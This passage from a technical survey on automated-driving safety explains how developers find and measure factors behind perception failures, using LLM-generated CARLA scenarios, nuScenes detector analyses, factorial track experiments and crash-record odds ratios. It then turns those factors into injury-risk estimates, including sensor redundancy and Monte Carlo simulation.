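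*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses a similar loop for driving in the CARLA simulator. It divides the area around the car into eight positions, and a language model plans how other vehicles move between these positions and at what speeds. A stronger language model changes the strategy when the search stops making progress. Of its scenarios, 90.8% ended in a collision, compared with 79.1% for a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most dangerous scenarios.

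Other vehicles can produce a high collision rate just by ramming the car, so Ghazal and colleagues check whether the car could have avoided each collision. They call a collision avoidable if, at some point in the last two seconds before impact, the car had at least five metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop. At 72 km/h, the car needs 32.3 metres of clear road, assuming braking at 6.5 m/s² and a margin of 1.5 metres.

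In tests of CARLA's built-in autopilot, 60% of the collisions were avoidable on average. The share was 40% under one rule for the car's speed and 80% under the other, so the number of collisions alone is a poor measure of how well the autopilot drives. The researchers chose the limits themselves and call the result weak evidence of a flaw that developers could correct.

The built-in autopilot does not rely on a trained detector, and the search varies traffic rather than weather or light. These collisions can therefore reveal dangerous manoeuvres by other vehicles, but not the conditions in which a camera misses those vehicles.

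### Missing labels and chance findings

Developers can test a newly suggested cause only if their data have labels for it. Adee and colleagues had no labels for cars on trailers or construction sites, so they could not test those suggestions. They propose automating part of the labelling and ranking the suggestions by how promising they are. Automatic labels take little effort to produce but can be inaccurate. In BDD100k, only 48% of CLIP's "not blurry" labels and 71% of its "blurry" labels were correct. With these values, the correction formula divides by 0.19, which magnifies any random error about fivefold. Gannamaneni and colleagues discard results when this divisor is close to zero.

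Searching through many possible causes also produces chance findings. If none of HiBug2's 3,666 groups had a real weakness, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 183 significant results. With 102 hypotheses, there would be about five. Zhang and colleagues also ran their test with a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings, and the results remained stable.

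Adee and colleagues rely on the experts to recognise chance results, and the experts put 29 of the 62 scenes flagged for missed objects down to chance. But people can find something unusual in almost any traffic scene. The researchers could have checked for this by mixing in unflagged scenes without telling the experts which ones they were. If the experts had named traffic density just as often in the unflagged scenes, the flagged scenes would have been weak evidence that it is a risk factor.

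Developers should also confirm a suspected cause on data other than those in which they found it. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a paper on auditing language models, requires this separation before the results of subgroup searches are used. The Bosch study drew its training and test data at random from the same collection of recordings. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that such data are usually highly correlated and suggest repeating the random split. Repetition makes the result less dependent on any one split, but a peculiarity of the original drives would appear in every split. Testing on new drives on other roads would provide stronger evidence.

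### Simulated worlds and human explanations

A simulator contains only what its developers modelled. The reflective strips that stopped two cars from recognising a pedestrian would cause no failure in a simulator that draws them as ordinary grey fabric. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge this gap but reply that engineers can rebuild the generated layouts in the real world, and they cite earlier work in which even a crude simulation revealed errors in a robot's navigation. This reply is convincing for planning errors that depend on where objects are, but weaker for perception errors, which may depend on details of light and material that the simulator leaves out.

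Simulation does make it easier to check an explanation. Engineers who suspect that the cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point is the cause can move it, leave everything else unchanged and run the scenario again. With recorded data, they have to find two scenes that differ only in the suspected cause, and such a pair may not exist.

In most of these methods, people still have to name the cause. Adee and colleagues see this as an advantage over programs that learn the whole Bayesian network from data, because those programs can use only the variables in the dataset. The experts recognised cars loaded on a trailer as a possible cause even though the data had no label for them.

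## Measuring how strongly each factor affects performance

Once a possible cause has been identified, developers need to know how much it affects performance. A factor that shortens detection distance by one metre may need no remedy, while one that halves it may require a lower speed or another sensor. Developers can estimate a factor's effect from errors in recorded data, or change the factor deliberately and measure the result.

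### Pedestrian errors in recorded data

Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, examined which factors are associated with errors in detecting pedestrians in the nuScenes dataset. They ran six detectors on about 6,000 samples from 150 scenes. A pedestrian counted as found if the detector reported one within two metres of the true position, seen from above. They set each detector's confidence threshold to maximise its F1 score.

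| Detector | Sensor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Camera | 57% | 69% |
| MonoDIS | Camera | 52% | 73% |
| SpatialDETR | Camera | 53% | 72% |
| Megvii | LiDAR | 72% | 88% |
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 63% | 71% |
| TransFusion-L | LiDAR | 85% | 82% |

For every pedestrian, they recorded the distance, speed, posture, orientation, occlusion and apparent size (the angle the person fills in the sensor's view). They also recorded the place and time, and took the weather from the nearest weather station. A false positive has no real pedestrian to measure, so they used the distance, size and orientation of the reported bounding box instead.

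They then measured the link between each factor and the errors in three ways:

- Kendall's tau shows whether the outcome rises or falls steadily with the factor. It compares pairs of pedestrians and, in its simplest form, equals (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs. It runs from −1 to 1.
- Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the factor reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It is zero if the two are independent. It picks up any pattern, including one that rises and then falls, but gives no direction.
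- A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on a prediction. Here it predicted from all the factors together whether a detector would find a given pedestrian. Shapley values then divided each prediction among the factors.

To calculate a Shapley value, a program adds the factors to the prediction one at a time and averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Suppose the average predicted chance that the system misses a pedestrian is 40%, and for one distant, half-occluded pedestrian it is 80%. If distance is added first, it contributes 30 percentage points and occlusion contributes the other 10. If occlusion is added first, each contributes 20. Distance therefore gets (30 + 20) / 2 = 25 points and occlusion gets 15. Averaging the size of each factor's contributions over all pedestrians gives a ranking of the factors.

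For the camera detectors, distance, apparent size and occlusion ranked at or near the top on all three measures. Posture and speed mattered more for the LiDAR detectors, which missed people who were standing, sitting or lying down more often than people who were moving. Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest that the number and strength of laser echoes vary with a person's pose. Occlusion affected all six detectors. False positives from the camera detectors became more common with distance. In the forest model, false positives from the LiDAR detectors were most closely linked to the length of the reported box.

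The difference between the sensors is partly due to the equipment. The LiDAR on the nuScenes cars may have a longer range than the cameras. If so, a different camera would narrow the gap.

Weather seemed to have little effect, but the data contained hardly any bad weather. Rain never exceeded 3.4 mm an hour, while heavy rain starts at about 6 mm. Visibility never fell below 6.3 km, while fog typically means less than 500 metres. The coldest recording was at 21.7°C, which rules out snow and ice. These results are therefore not evidence that the detectors would cope with fog or heavy rain.

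The data also reveal less about weather than the number of samples suggests. Each 20-second scene has a single weather reading, so the 6,000 samples contain at most 150 readings. This may explain why wind direction and time of day had some of the highest mutual information with the LiDAR detectors' errors among the environmental factors, even though wind is unlikely to make a pedestrian harder to detect. All the samples from one scene share the same wind direction, so wind direction can identify the scene and correlate with whatever else made detection difficult there.

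### Why the measures disagreed about PointPillars

For PointPillars, Kendall's tau and mutual information both showed a strong link between missed detections and the pedestrian's posture and speed. These two factors had little influence in the random forest, where the length of the pedestrian's bounding box ranked first and distance and location also ranked high.

One likely reason is that the first two measures evaluate each factor alone, while the forest uses all of them together. A walking person's stride makes the box longer, so length carries some of the same information as posture and speed. Once the forest has used length, posture and speed add little. Kuznietsov and colleagues could have tested this by removing length and retraining the forest. If posture had then ranked first, it would have shown that the forest could use either factor in place of the other.

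Chance also affects which factors a forest uses. Several forests can predict errors equally well while relying on different factors, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. A Shapley value describes one forest's predictions, and the detector itself may work differently.

The two simpler measures can also disagree. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians seen from the side but finds those seen from the front or back. As a person turns through a full circle, the miss rate rises and falls twice, so Kendall's tau stays near zero even though orientation affects detection. In this study, orientation had a low tau and fairly high mutual information, so a developer who used only tau would have dropped it from the list.

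### Screening factors on a test track

In recorded data, nobody chooses which conditions occur together. In a designed experiment, engineers do. Werling and colleagues describe how BMW used such experiments for its Level 3 system to reduce a long list of candidate factors to the few that matter, a step called factor screening. It relies on the observation that a small number of factors, alone or in pairs, usually cause most of the variation in a complex system. The procedure has five steps:

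1. Experts list the factors that might affect a quantity such as a sensor's detection distance, and take a realistic range for each from the ODD.
2. Engineers choose which combinations to test. They remove impossible ones, such as rain in a tunnel, and decide when the safety driver must step in.
3. Test drivers run the combinations on a track with dummy targets, while instruments record the sensor data and the true positions.
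4. The engineers feed the recordings through the perception software and calculate the detection distances.
5. They estimate each factor's effect by regression and decide with the experts which factors to keep.

The recordings contain the raw sensor data, so the team can repeat step 4 with every new software version without returning to the track. They can also add an artificial error in this step, for example in the car's estimate of its own speed, and measure how the detection distance changes.

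Werling and colleagues illustrate the choice of combinations with a vehicle that partly blocks the lane ahead. Each of four factors has a low level, coded −1, and a high level, coded +1:

| Factor | Low (−1) | High (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁: sideways offset of the other vehicle | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| x₂: orientation of the other vehicle | 0° | 30° |
| x₃: speed of the test car | 8 m/s | 17 m/s |
| x₄: rain | 0 mm/h | 3 mm/h |

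The simplest plan changes one factor at a time. The team tests all four factors at their low levels, then raises each in turn while the others stay low. This gives five combinations, and 20 runs of each make 100 runs. The team then fits a regression:

detection distance = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄ + noise

Each coefficient β comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. If the interval excludes zero, the team treats the factor as significant. In this example, offset and speed were significant, but orientation and rain were not.

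A full factorial design tests every combination of factor levels, of which there were 2⁴ = 16 here. The team ran each combination six times, for a total of only 96 runs. The regression could now include interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. This time, orientation and its interaction with speed were both significant.

The first plan missed orientation for a simple reason. Werling and colleagues generated the data from a known formula, so the correct answer is available:

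y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise

At low speed, x₃ is −1 and the two terms with x₂ become −2x₂ + 2x₂ = 0, so orientation has no effect. At high speed they become −4x₂, one of the largest effects in the example. The one-at-a-time plan changed orientation only at low speed, so more runs of the same plan would not have revealed this effect. It would also have given a coefficient for speed of about 5 instead of 3, because it changed speed only while x₂ was −1. The figures illustrate the method and are not realistic. In the formula, for example, a faster car detects the obstacle from further away.

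The factorial design also gave confidence intervals about a third narrower, because every run contributes to the estimate for all four factors. Each factor's effect is estimated from 48 runs at the high level and 48 at the low level, compared with 20 at each level in the first plan.

With ten factors, a full factorial design would need 1,024 combinations. Engineers can run a carefully chosen fraction of them, but then they cannot tell some effects apart. Suppose a team tests four factors in eight combinations and always sets x₄ = x₁x₂x₃. Then x₃x₄ always has the same value as x₁x₂, so the team cannot tell which of the two interactions caused a change. It has to assume from expert knowledge that one of them is negligible, or run more tests.

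A factor whose confidence interval includes zero may still have a large effect if the interval is wide. In that case, Werling and colleagues advise including the factor or running more experiments. They also keep a weak factor if it affects several sensors, because BMW's braking decision depends on at least two of them working. Even a good set of factors may leave much of the variation in performance unexplained. In another of their examples, offset, orientation and speed accounted for 48% of the variance in the logarithm of a sensor's detection distance.

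### A worked example: rain and darkness

A smaller invented experiment shows how to calculate an interaction. A team measures the average distance at which a detector finds a pedestrian in four conditions:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 100 m | 85 m |
| Rain | 90 m | 55 m |

Rain shortens the distance by 10 metres in the day and by 30 metres at night, so its average effect is (−10 − 30) / 2 = −20 metres. Darkness shortens it by 15 metres in dry weather and by 35 metres in rain, so its average effect is (−15 − 35) / 2 = −25 metres. The interaction is half the difference between the two effects of rain, (−30 − (−10)) / 2 = −10 metres. Using the two effects of darkness gives the same result, (−35 − (−15)) / 2 = −10 metres.

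With −1 for day and dry and +1 for night and rain, the regression is:

distance = 82.5 − 10 × rain − 12.5 × night − 5 × rain × night

Each coefficient is half the corresponding effect, because going from −1 to +1 is a change of two. For a rainy night, the formula gives 82.5 − 10 − 12.5 − 5 = 55 metres.

Suppose the car needs 70 metres to stop. A team that tested rain only by day and darkness only in dry weather would subtract 10 and 15 from 100 and expect 75 metres on a rainy night. It would conclude that the car could stop in time, but the true distance is 55 metres, which is 15 metres too short. Multiplying the remaining fractions also gives too high an estimate, since 100 × 0.90 × 0.85 is 76.5 metres.

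### Interactions in track tests

The tests of high-visibility clothing by AAA form a real experiment of this type, with two levels of light and two outfits. Each car made five runs in each condition. The table shows in how many of them it avoided the dummy:

| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
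| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The outfit made no difference to the Accord or the Malibu by day, but at night the Accord had two fewer successful runs with it and the Malibu had two more. Averaged over the two cars, the outfit would appear to have no effect. The Tesla's emergency brake did not act in any of the five daytime runs with ordinary clothing. Three of those runs still succeeded because an electric car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator.

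Five runs are too few to show whether these night-time differences are real. If clothing made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the Accord's in about 44% of such comparisons, and one at least as large as the Malibu's in about 52%. Measuring distances, as BMW does, gives more evidence from the same number of runs than counting only hits and misses. At night, the Malibu warned at an average of 14.3 metres with the high-visibility outfit. With ordinary clothing, it warned at 10.8 metres in four runs and not at all in the fifth.

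Kidd and Spivey used a larger factorial design, combining every outfit and lighting level with two crossing directions. For the Mazda, raising the lighting from none to 20 lux increased the average speed reduction by 54 percentage points when the dummy wore black, but made little difference when it wore white. An average over all four outfits would hide this interaction. In two extra conditions, they switched to high beams on an unlit road with the dummy in black, and the Honda's speed reduction rose from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

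An experiment with a missing combination cannot reveal an interaction. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, drove towards a parked car on a test track in Virginia that can produce artificial rain. For each detector, they calculated the greatest distance at which its detections were still reliable, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of "reliable":

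| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 m | 57 m | 4 m |
| Grounding DINO | 93 m | 87 m | 30 m |
| DyHead | 71 m | 66 m | 22 m |
| YOLOX | 73 m | 52 m | 24 m |
| GLIP | 60 m | 43 m | 37 m |

The ranking of the detectors changes completely between a clear day and a rainy night. Deformable DETR drops from first to last, and GLIP rises from last to first. Jiang and colleagues recorded no clear night, so it is unclear whether darkness alone accounts for all or only a small part of the 53 metres that Deformable DETR loses between the rainy day and the rainy night.

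They also repeated the rainy-night test with street lights. The reliable distance for the parked car increased with four of the five detectors, but for a pedestrian dummy it decreased with all five, from 24 to 14 metres for GLIP. Lighting that helps a system find one type of object may therefore not help it find another, although the detectors in this test had no special training on traffic scenes.

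Sprinklers used in track experiments may not produce the same mix of drop sizes as natural rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) therefore compares the two by the distribution of drop sizes and by the number and strength of LiDAR echoes from a target. The natural-rain reference contains 728 sets of recordings at up to 20 mm an hour. If the two kinds of rain differ, a track experiment still measures the effect of sprinkler rain correctly, but that effect may not match the effect of natural rain.

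### How degraded perception affects end-to-end driving

With an end-to-end model, engineers want to know how much a factor worsens the driving, which may differ from how much it worsens detection. Delcore studied this in a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation* (2026). He tested two research models, UniAD and ST-P3, on driving data altered to create 24 conditions, covering weather, lighting, sensor failures and image distortions. Both models output a path as well as intermediate results, such as detected objects.

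Delcore scored the resulting driving with a measure called Total Risk, which adds up the severity of incidents based on the time until the incident, the distance and the impact. He then trained a predictor that uses the model's intermediate outputs to estimate how much Total Risk differs from its value in normal conditions.

The same fault had opposite effects on the two models. When cameras failed, UniAD produced no detections, so a planner relying on it may drive into an obstacle. ST-P3 reported objects that did not exist, which may make a planner brake unnecessarily. A single figure for sensitivity to camera failure would hide this difference, and Delcore concludes that each design needs its own safety measures.

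The models' early-stage outputs best indicated increased risk, which suggests that engineers can often see degradation in the perception outputs before the path goes wrong. Predictors trained on mild conditions failed badly in severe ones, although those trained on severe conditions worked reliably in milder ones. Engineers therefore cannot safely extend results measured only at mild levels of a factor to severe levels, at least for these two models.

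*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example of an error that spreads. UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead, so its later outputs contained no information about the bus. A separate collision monitor that relied on those outputs then failed to predict the crash. In another scene, UniAD detected a road user coming from the side but still planned to drive straight on. Better perception would have helped only in the first case.

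Fang and colleagues measured how much strong image noise can increase path error. Under the highest level of artificial noise, ST-P3's average path error was still 4.60 metres after their method had recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. The noise changed only the camera images, so the extra error must have come from them.

A hazard in the scene can worsen driving even when the images are clear. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) compares seven end-to-end models in reconstructed scenes with and without an added pedestrian who moves dangerously. The average driving score fell from 88.8 to 47.4 when the pedestrian was added. The route completion component fell by 36.6 points and the collision avoidance component by 12.9, while the component for staying on the drivable surface hardly changed. These scores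 alone do not show whether the models missed the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and reacted badly.

### What crash records can add

Track tests and recordings cover few crashes, so researchers have also looked for risk factors in accident reports. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared 1,099 crashes of vehicles with Level 4 systems and 1,001 crashes of vehicles with Level 2 driver assistance to about 35,000 crashes of ordinary cars. A matched case-control study pairs each case with controls that resemble it in other respects, then compares how often a factor occurs in the two groups.

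They express the result as an odds ratio. The odds of a factor are the number of crashes with it divided by the number without it, and the odds ratio divides the odds for automated vehicles by those for human drivers. These are the ratios for the Level 4 vehicles:

| Condition | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 |
| Turning | 1.99 |
| Rear-end crash | 0.46 |
| Rain | 0.34 |
| Side impact | 0.17 |

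Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that rapid changes in light confuse the sensors at dawn and dusk, and that radar gives the vehicles an advantage over people in rain. Both explanations are physically plausible, but the data cannot confirm them because they contain only crashes. Nobody knows from these records how many kilometres each group drove at dusk without crashing. The odds ratio mixes the danger of a condition with the time spent in it:

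odds ratio = (ratio of relative dangers) × (ratio of exposure odds)

Suppose dusk is no more dangerous for automated vehicles than for human drivers, but automated vehicles do 20% of their driving at dusk and human drivers do 5% (invented figures). The odds of driving at dusk are then 20/80 = 0.25 for automated vehicles and 5/95 = 0.053 for human drivers. The odds ratio is about 4.75, close to the published figure, even if the sensors have no weakness at dusk.

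The unmatched data also differ from the matched results. In the unmatched data, 3.5% of the crashes of automated vehicles happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% for human drivers. For rain, the shares were 11% and 5%, which seems to contradict the low odds ratio. However, most of the rain crashes involved Level 2 cars, whose share of crashes in rain was almost 14 percentage points higher than that of Level 4 vehicles. This puts the Level 4 share at roughly 4.5%, slightly below that of human drivers. The dawn and dusk figures have no such simple explanation, and because that result reverses when researchers match the data, it depends heavily on how they matched it.

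Many of the crashes also provide little information about learned functions. In 79% of the rear-end crashes between a Level 4 vehicle and an ordinary car, the ordinary car hit the Level 4 vehicle. In 72% of those where the Level 4 vehicle hit the ordinary car, a person was driving the Level 4 vehicle.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because its California reports end in June 2023, and the vehicles and their software have changed since. He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving*, applied a newer method to California's crash reports. They trained a model to predict crash severity and ranked the factors by Shapley values. They also searched driverless taxi data from China for patterns in emergency braking. The factors that stood out across these analyses and a survey of road users included weekdays, multi-lane roads, central medians and adverse surroundings.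 The crash analysis concerns severity, so a factor that causes many minor crashes could rank low.

More recent figures for whole fleets look favourable, even at junctions. AutoTrader.ca's *edge cases are the final frontier for self driving vehicles* (2025) cites 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections for Waymo. This second-hand figure need not contradict the high odds ratio for turning. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance, ten of them while turning, and automated vehicles have 20 over the same distance, four of them while turning. The odds ratio for turning is (4/16) / (10/90) = 2.25, although automated vehicles have 60% fewer turning crashes. The ratio shows where the remaining crashes are concentrated, so a rate per kilometre is needed to tell whether turning has become safer.

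Crash records are more convincing when they agree with experiments. Kidd and Spivey cite a 2022 study by Cicchino in which automatic braking for pedestrians reduced police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%, but had no benefit on unlit roads at night. This agrees with track tests in which several cars performed poorly in the dark. The same flaw in the data is unlikely to explain both findings, because the track tests held speed and the dummy's path fixed.

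### When a correlation shows a cause

A developer can use a correlation to predict where a detector will fail without knowing the cause, as long as the correlation remains stable. Choosing a remedy requires knowing the cause. For example, a better wiper or a rain-resistant detector may help if rain itself causes misses, but neither will help if the rainy recordings happened to come from darker streets and the darkness caused the misses.

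A factor that influences both the suspected cause and the errors is called a confounder. In this invented example, rain has no effect, but most of the rainy recordings come from the night:

| | Dry recordings | Rainy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians seen by day | 80% | 20% |
| Pedestrians seen at night | 20% | 80% |
| Miss rate by day | 5% | 5% |
| Miss rate at night | 15% | 15% |
| Overall miss rate | 7% | 13% |

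Rain appears to almost double the miss rate. The difference disappears when the developer compares dry and rainy recordings separately for day and night. This adjustment requires data on the time of day, and it would not remove the effect of an unrecorded confounder, such as a worn windscreen wiper.

A developer can also adjust for too many factors. A distant pedestrian is harder to detect by camera mainly because they look small. If a developer compares only pedestrians of the same apparent size, distance will hardly seem to matter, even though distance makes them look small. Kuznietsov and colleagues included both factors in their forest, so the Shapley values divide the effect between them. Werling and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects when data on several factors together are scarce. Such a diagram helps a team decide which factors to hold constant.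 The team should adjust for factors that influence both the suspected cause and the error, but not for the steps through which that cause leads to the error.

Recorded data best support a causal conclusion when four conditions hold. First, the team has measured the important confounders. Second, each level of the factor occurs alongside each level of the others, such as rain both by day and at night. Third, the effect appears in many independent drives, since 40 samples from one 20-second scene are closer to one observation than to 40. Fourth, errors do not influence how the data are collected, whereas they do in crash records. The weather results from nuScenes fail at least the third condition, while the distance results come much closer to meeting all four.

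Experiments avoid most confounding because engineers set the factor themselves. Running the tests in random order also keeps gradual changes, such as a setting sun or warming sensors, from coinciding with one level of the factor. BMW's method only partly randomizes the order, because wetting and drying a track between runs takes too long and engineers therefore group some runs. Corruption benchmarks compare the same image with and without an artificial effect. This removes confounding altogether, but the artificial effect may not resemble the real one.

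An experiment that changes two factors together cannot separate their effects. AAA's outfit combined bright fluorescent fabric with reflective strips, so the tests cannot show which of the two affected the Accord. Similarly, LiDAR detectors miss standing people more often than walking ones, but posture and movement change together, so it is unclear which matters. People who stand still may also be more likely to be in groups or next to walls. Engineers could place one dummy in an open space at a fixed distance and record it in standing and walking poses, each both at rest and on a moving platform. The four combinations would let them estimate the effects of pose and movement and the interaction between the two.

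## Turning measured factors into estimates of risk

The risk a factor creates depends on its effect on the error rate, how often vehicles encounter it, and how likely an error is to hurt somebody. ISO 26262 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and ISO 21448 adopts that definition. Harm in these standards means injury to people and excludes damage to property, as Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) note in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*.

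### From encounters to injuries

For a sudden event that requires a reaction, Werling and colleagues calculate the risk as a product:

injuries per hour = encounters per hour × chance of hazardous behaviour × chance of a collision × chance of an injury

Each probability assumes the previous step has happened. For a situation that lasts, such as following a lorry, the first two terms become the share of driving time spent in that situation and the number of hazardous behaviours per hour spent in it.

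Two simplified examples for a traffic jam system show how the formula is used to sort hazards. A tree falls into the gap between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacts, always hits the tree and severely injures somebody in one case out of ten, there would be 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours, which Werling and colleagues accept without a countermeasure. The car meets a stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane every 50 hours. If the car never braked and one collision in ten were fatal, somebody would die every 500 hours. To stay within one death per billion hours, the car may fail to react in at most one of every two million encounters.

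Developers often set the overall limit by comparison with human drivers. In the same example, human drivers in similar traffic have 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. The automated system's total rate across all hazards has to be lower than that, with a safety margin.

Estimates of exposure can come from several sources. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) expresses exposure as the expected number of encounters per hour and estimates it by searching driving data for combinations of tags, such as "leading vehicle" and "driving slower". *The missing link* (2021) suggests weather bureaus as a source for rain and visibility, and sales statistics for the colours and shapes of vehicles. It also notes that these frequencies vary with where the vehicles will drive.

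ISO 21448 uses "exposure" more narrowly, for circumstances in which a hazard can cause harm. Another car close behind is such a circumstance when a car brakes because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. A risk estimate needs both the frequency of these circumstances and the frequency with which the car meets the triggering condition, here the road sign. The standard calls the second frequency "occurrence", but Putze and colleagues point out that it never formally defines the term.

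Engineers can also work backwards from an acceptable rate of harm to an acceptable rate of errors. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain how ISO 21448 does this. For unnecessary braking, the calculation is:

acceptable rate of unnecessary braking = acceptable rate of severe injuries / (chance that a vehicle is close behind × chance that its driver cannot avoid a collision × chance that the collision causes a severe injury)

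With invented chances of 20%, 10% and 5%, the product in brackets is 0.001. If one severe injury per 100 million hours is acceptable, the car may brake unnecessarily once every 100,000 hours. This makes testing much easier. If unnecessary braking occurs independently and at a constant rate, a test without a single failure has to last at least:

test time = −ln(permitted chance that an unacceptable system passes) / acceptable rate

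For a permitted chance of 5%, that is about 300,000 hours without unnecessary braking, compared with 300 million hours without a severe injury. Betschinske and colleagues warn that the formula assumes a strict sequence of steps and a single hazardous behaviour. If several behaviours can cause the same harm, engineers have to add their contributions. The chances can also depend on the system, because an automated car's driving affects the situations it gets into.

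### Rare and common factors

The invented figures below show the formula applied to three factors for a pedestrian detector. The third column is the increase in the chance that the car fails to brake, compared with clear daylight.

| Factor | Encounters with a pedestrian in the lane, per million hours | Added chance of failure | Chance of severe injury after a failure | Added severe injuries per million hours |
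|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 200 | 0.5% | 30% | 0.30 |
| Dense fog | 2 | 20% | 10% | 0.04 |
| Low sun on a wet road | 5 | 40% | 30% | 0.60 |

Dense fog raises the failure rate 40 times as much as darkness does, but it adds far fewer injuries because it is rare and the car drives slowly in it. Low sun on a wet road is also rare, but its effect is so large that it adds twice as many injuries as darkness. Ranking the factors by effect alone would put fog second, and ranking them by exposure alone would put darkness first. The ranking also depends on the region. In a valley with 20 times as much fog, fog would add 0.80 injuries and rank first.

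The rows can be added only if no encounter belongs to more than one of them. Otherwise, an encounter on a foggy night would be counted twice, once under fog and once under darkness. If fog and darkness interact, foggy nights would need a separate row.

Every figure in such a table is an estimate. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) points out that each estimate adds uncertainty, and uses conservative one-sided bounds for a safety argument. If a team calculates an upper bound for the exposure and another for the failure rate, each with a 2.5% chance of being too low, the product of the two bounds has at most a 5% chance of being too low. This method gives a higher estimate of risk, because both bounds lie above the most likely values.

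### Factors that weaken several sensors at once

No single sensor is likely to reach a failure rate of one in two million. BMW's design therefore brakes when two of three sensor channels request it. If the sensors fail independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the vote fails with this probability:

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

Werling and colleagues give an example in which the three sensors miss the pedestrian in 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 encounters. Because a sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters may still fail occasionally, they estimate each sensor's probability of a miss as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2). This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and the vote fails with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To reach the same estimate by testing only the complete system, engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure, which is 100 times as many encounters.

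The whole saving depends on independence. In an invented contrast, each sensor misses 0.2% of objects on average:

| How the misses occur | Chance that the vote fails |
|---|---|
| Independently, throughout all driving | 3 × 0.002² − 2 × 0.002³ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Only in 1% of driving, where each sensor independently misses 20% | 0.01 × (3 × 0.2² − 2 × 0.2³) = 1.04 × 10⁻³ |

The second system fails about 87 times as often, although each sensor has the same average miss rate. The shared factor, perhaps spray from a wet motorway, makes the sensors more likely to miss at the same time. Testing the sensors individually cannot reveal this difference. Even a joint test might not, because 1,000 representative encounters would contain only about one failed vote on average, and 35% of such tests would contain none.

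A shared factor can also help reduce risk. In this example, all the misses occur in 1% of driving, so a car that could recognise and avoid those conditions would remove the entire risk.

Using different types of sensor reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. When Zendel and colleagues checked Audi's driving data, for instance, particles in the air that disturbed the camera usually degraded the LiDAR as well. Werling and colleagues describe other examples:

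- Radar and LiDAR both sometimes struggle to distinguish a stationary object from the background.
- Rain shortens detection distances and makes the road slippery, so late braking coincides with long stopping distances.
- On a slippery road, a car may lose control of its steering and then also fail to stop, although stopping was its safety measure against steering failures.
- Lorries can be hard to track because of their length, and a collision with one may also cause different injuries from a collision with a car.

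In the last example, a detection error and its consequences are not independent, so multiplying the average miss rate by the average chance of injury would give the wrong risk, even with only one sensor.

BMW trains redundant channels on separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely, and estimates each sensor's performance for a particular scenario rather than for driving in general. Engineers can also use statistical models in which sensor errors depend on each other, but they have to estimate how strongly from very few joint failures. Betschinske and colleagues regard redundancy as a well-quantified way to reduce testing if engineers know the system's internal structure well enough to find shared weaknesses.

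### Simulating the combined risk

Once several factors influence each other, a simple product is no longer accurate enough. Werling and colleagues then simulate many encounters and average the results. For the vehicle that partly blocks the lane, they proceed as follows:

1. They draw the car's speed and the other vehicle's position and angle from distributions fitted to fleet data, including the correlations between them.
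2. They draw a detection distance for each sensor, which depends on these values.
3. They find the distance at which the second of the three channels requests braking.
4. They calculate the collision speed and, from that and the vehicles' masses, the chance of injury.
5. They repeat this 100,000 times and average the chance of injury.

The collision speed follows from the distance left when the brakes begin to act:

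collision speed = √(initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance left)

A car that starts braking at 60 km/h, 12 metres from an obstacle, and decelerates at 7 metres per second squared hits the obstacle at 38 km/h. A collision after a late detection therefore counts as less severe than one after a complete miss.

In their example, the average was 5.6 severe or fatal injuries per 100,000 encounters. With one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 injuries per million hours, over seven times the rate of 0.15 for human drivers from all hazards combined. The simulation showed that speed was a shared factor behind this risk, because at higher speeds all three sensors detected the obstacle later and the car needed more distance to stop. Fleet data showed that vehicles usually blocked the lane because of congestion in the next one. The team therefore capped how much faster the car may drive than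 the traffic beside it, which brought the risk within the limit.

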